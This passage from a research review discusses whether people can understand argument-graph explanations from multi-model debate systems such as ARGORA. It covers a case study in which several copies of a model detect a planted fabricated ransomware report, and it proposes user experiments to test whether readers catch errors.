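Experiments are needed to show whether people can understand and use these explanations. Ng and colleagues call their argument trees "intuitive to inspect", but their experiments measured accuracy. Yin and colleagues, Dejl and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all leave user tests to future work.

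Jin and colleagues examined one case in detail, a ransomware attack report that they fabricated and planted with four kinds of inconsistency, such as a web address that real attackers would have avoided. Three copies of Qwen3 14B, working through ARGORA, identified all four and correctly classified the report as fabricated. A single copy of the same model found none, and two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the report genuine. The case shows that ARGORA's output can include specific reasons that a reader could check, but it is a single example, and the researchers didn't test whether readers understood the output or noticed its mistakes.

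In a useful experiment, researchers would put one wrong arrow in the graph of a debate with a known answer. They would give some participants the graph and the computed verdict, and others the transcript and a model's written explanation of its own verdict, with an equivalent mistake. They would count how many people in each group found and corrected the mistake, and repeat the test with graphs of 10, 20 and 40 arguments. They could also pay some participants to obtain a particular verdict, true or not, and measure how often the person ruling on challenges accepted theirs.
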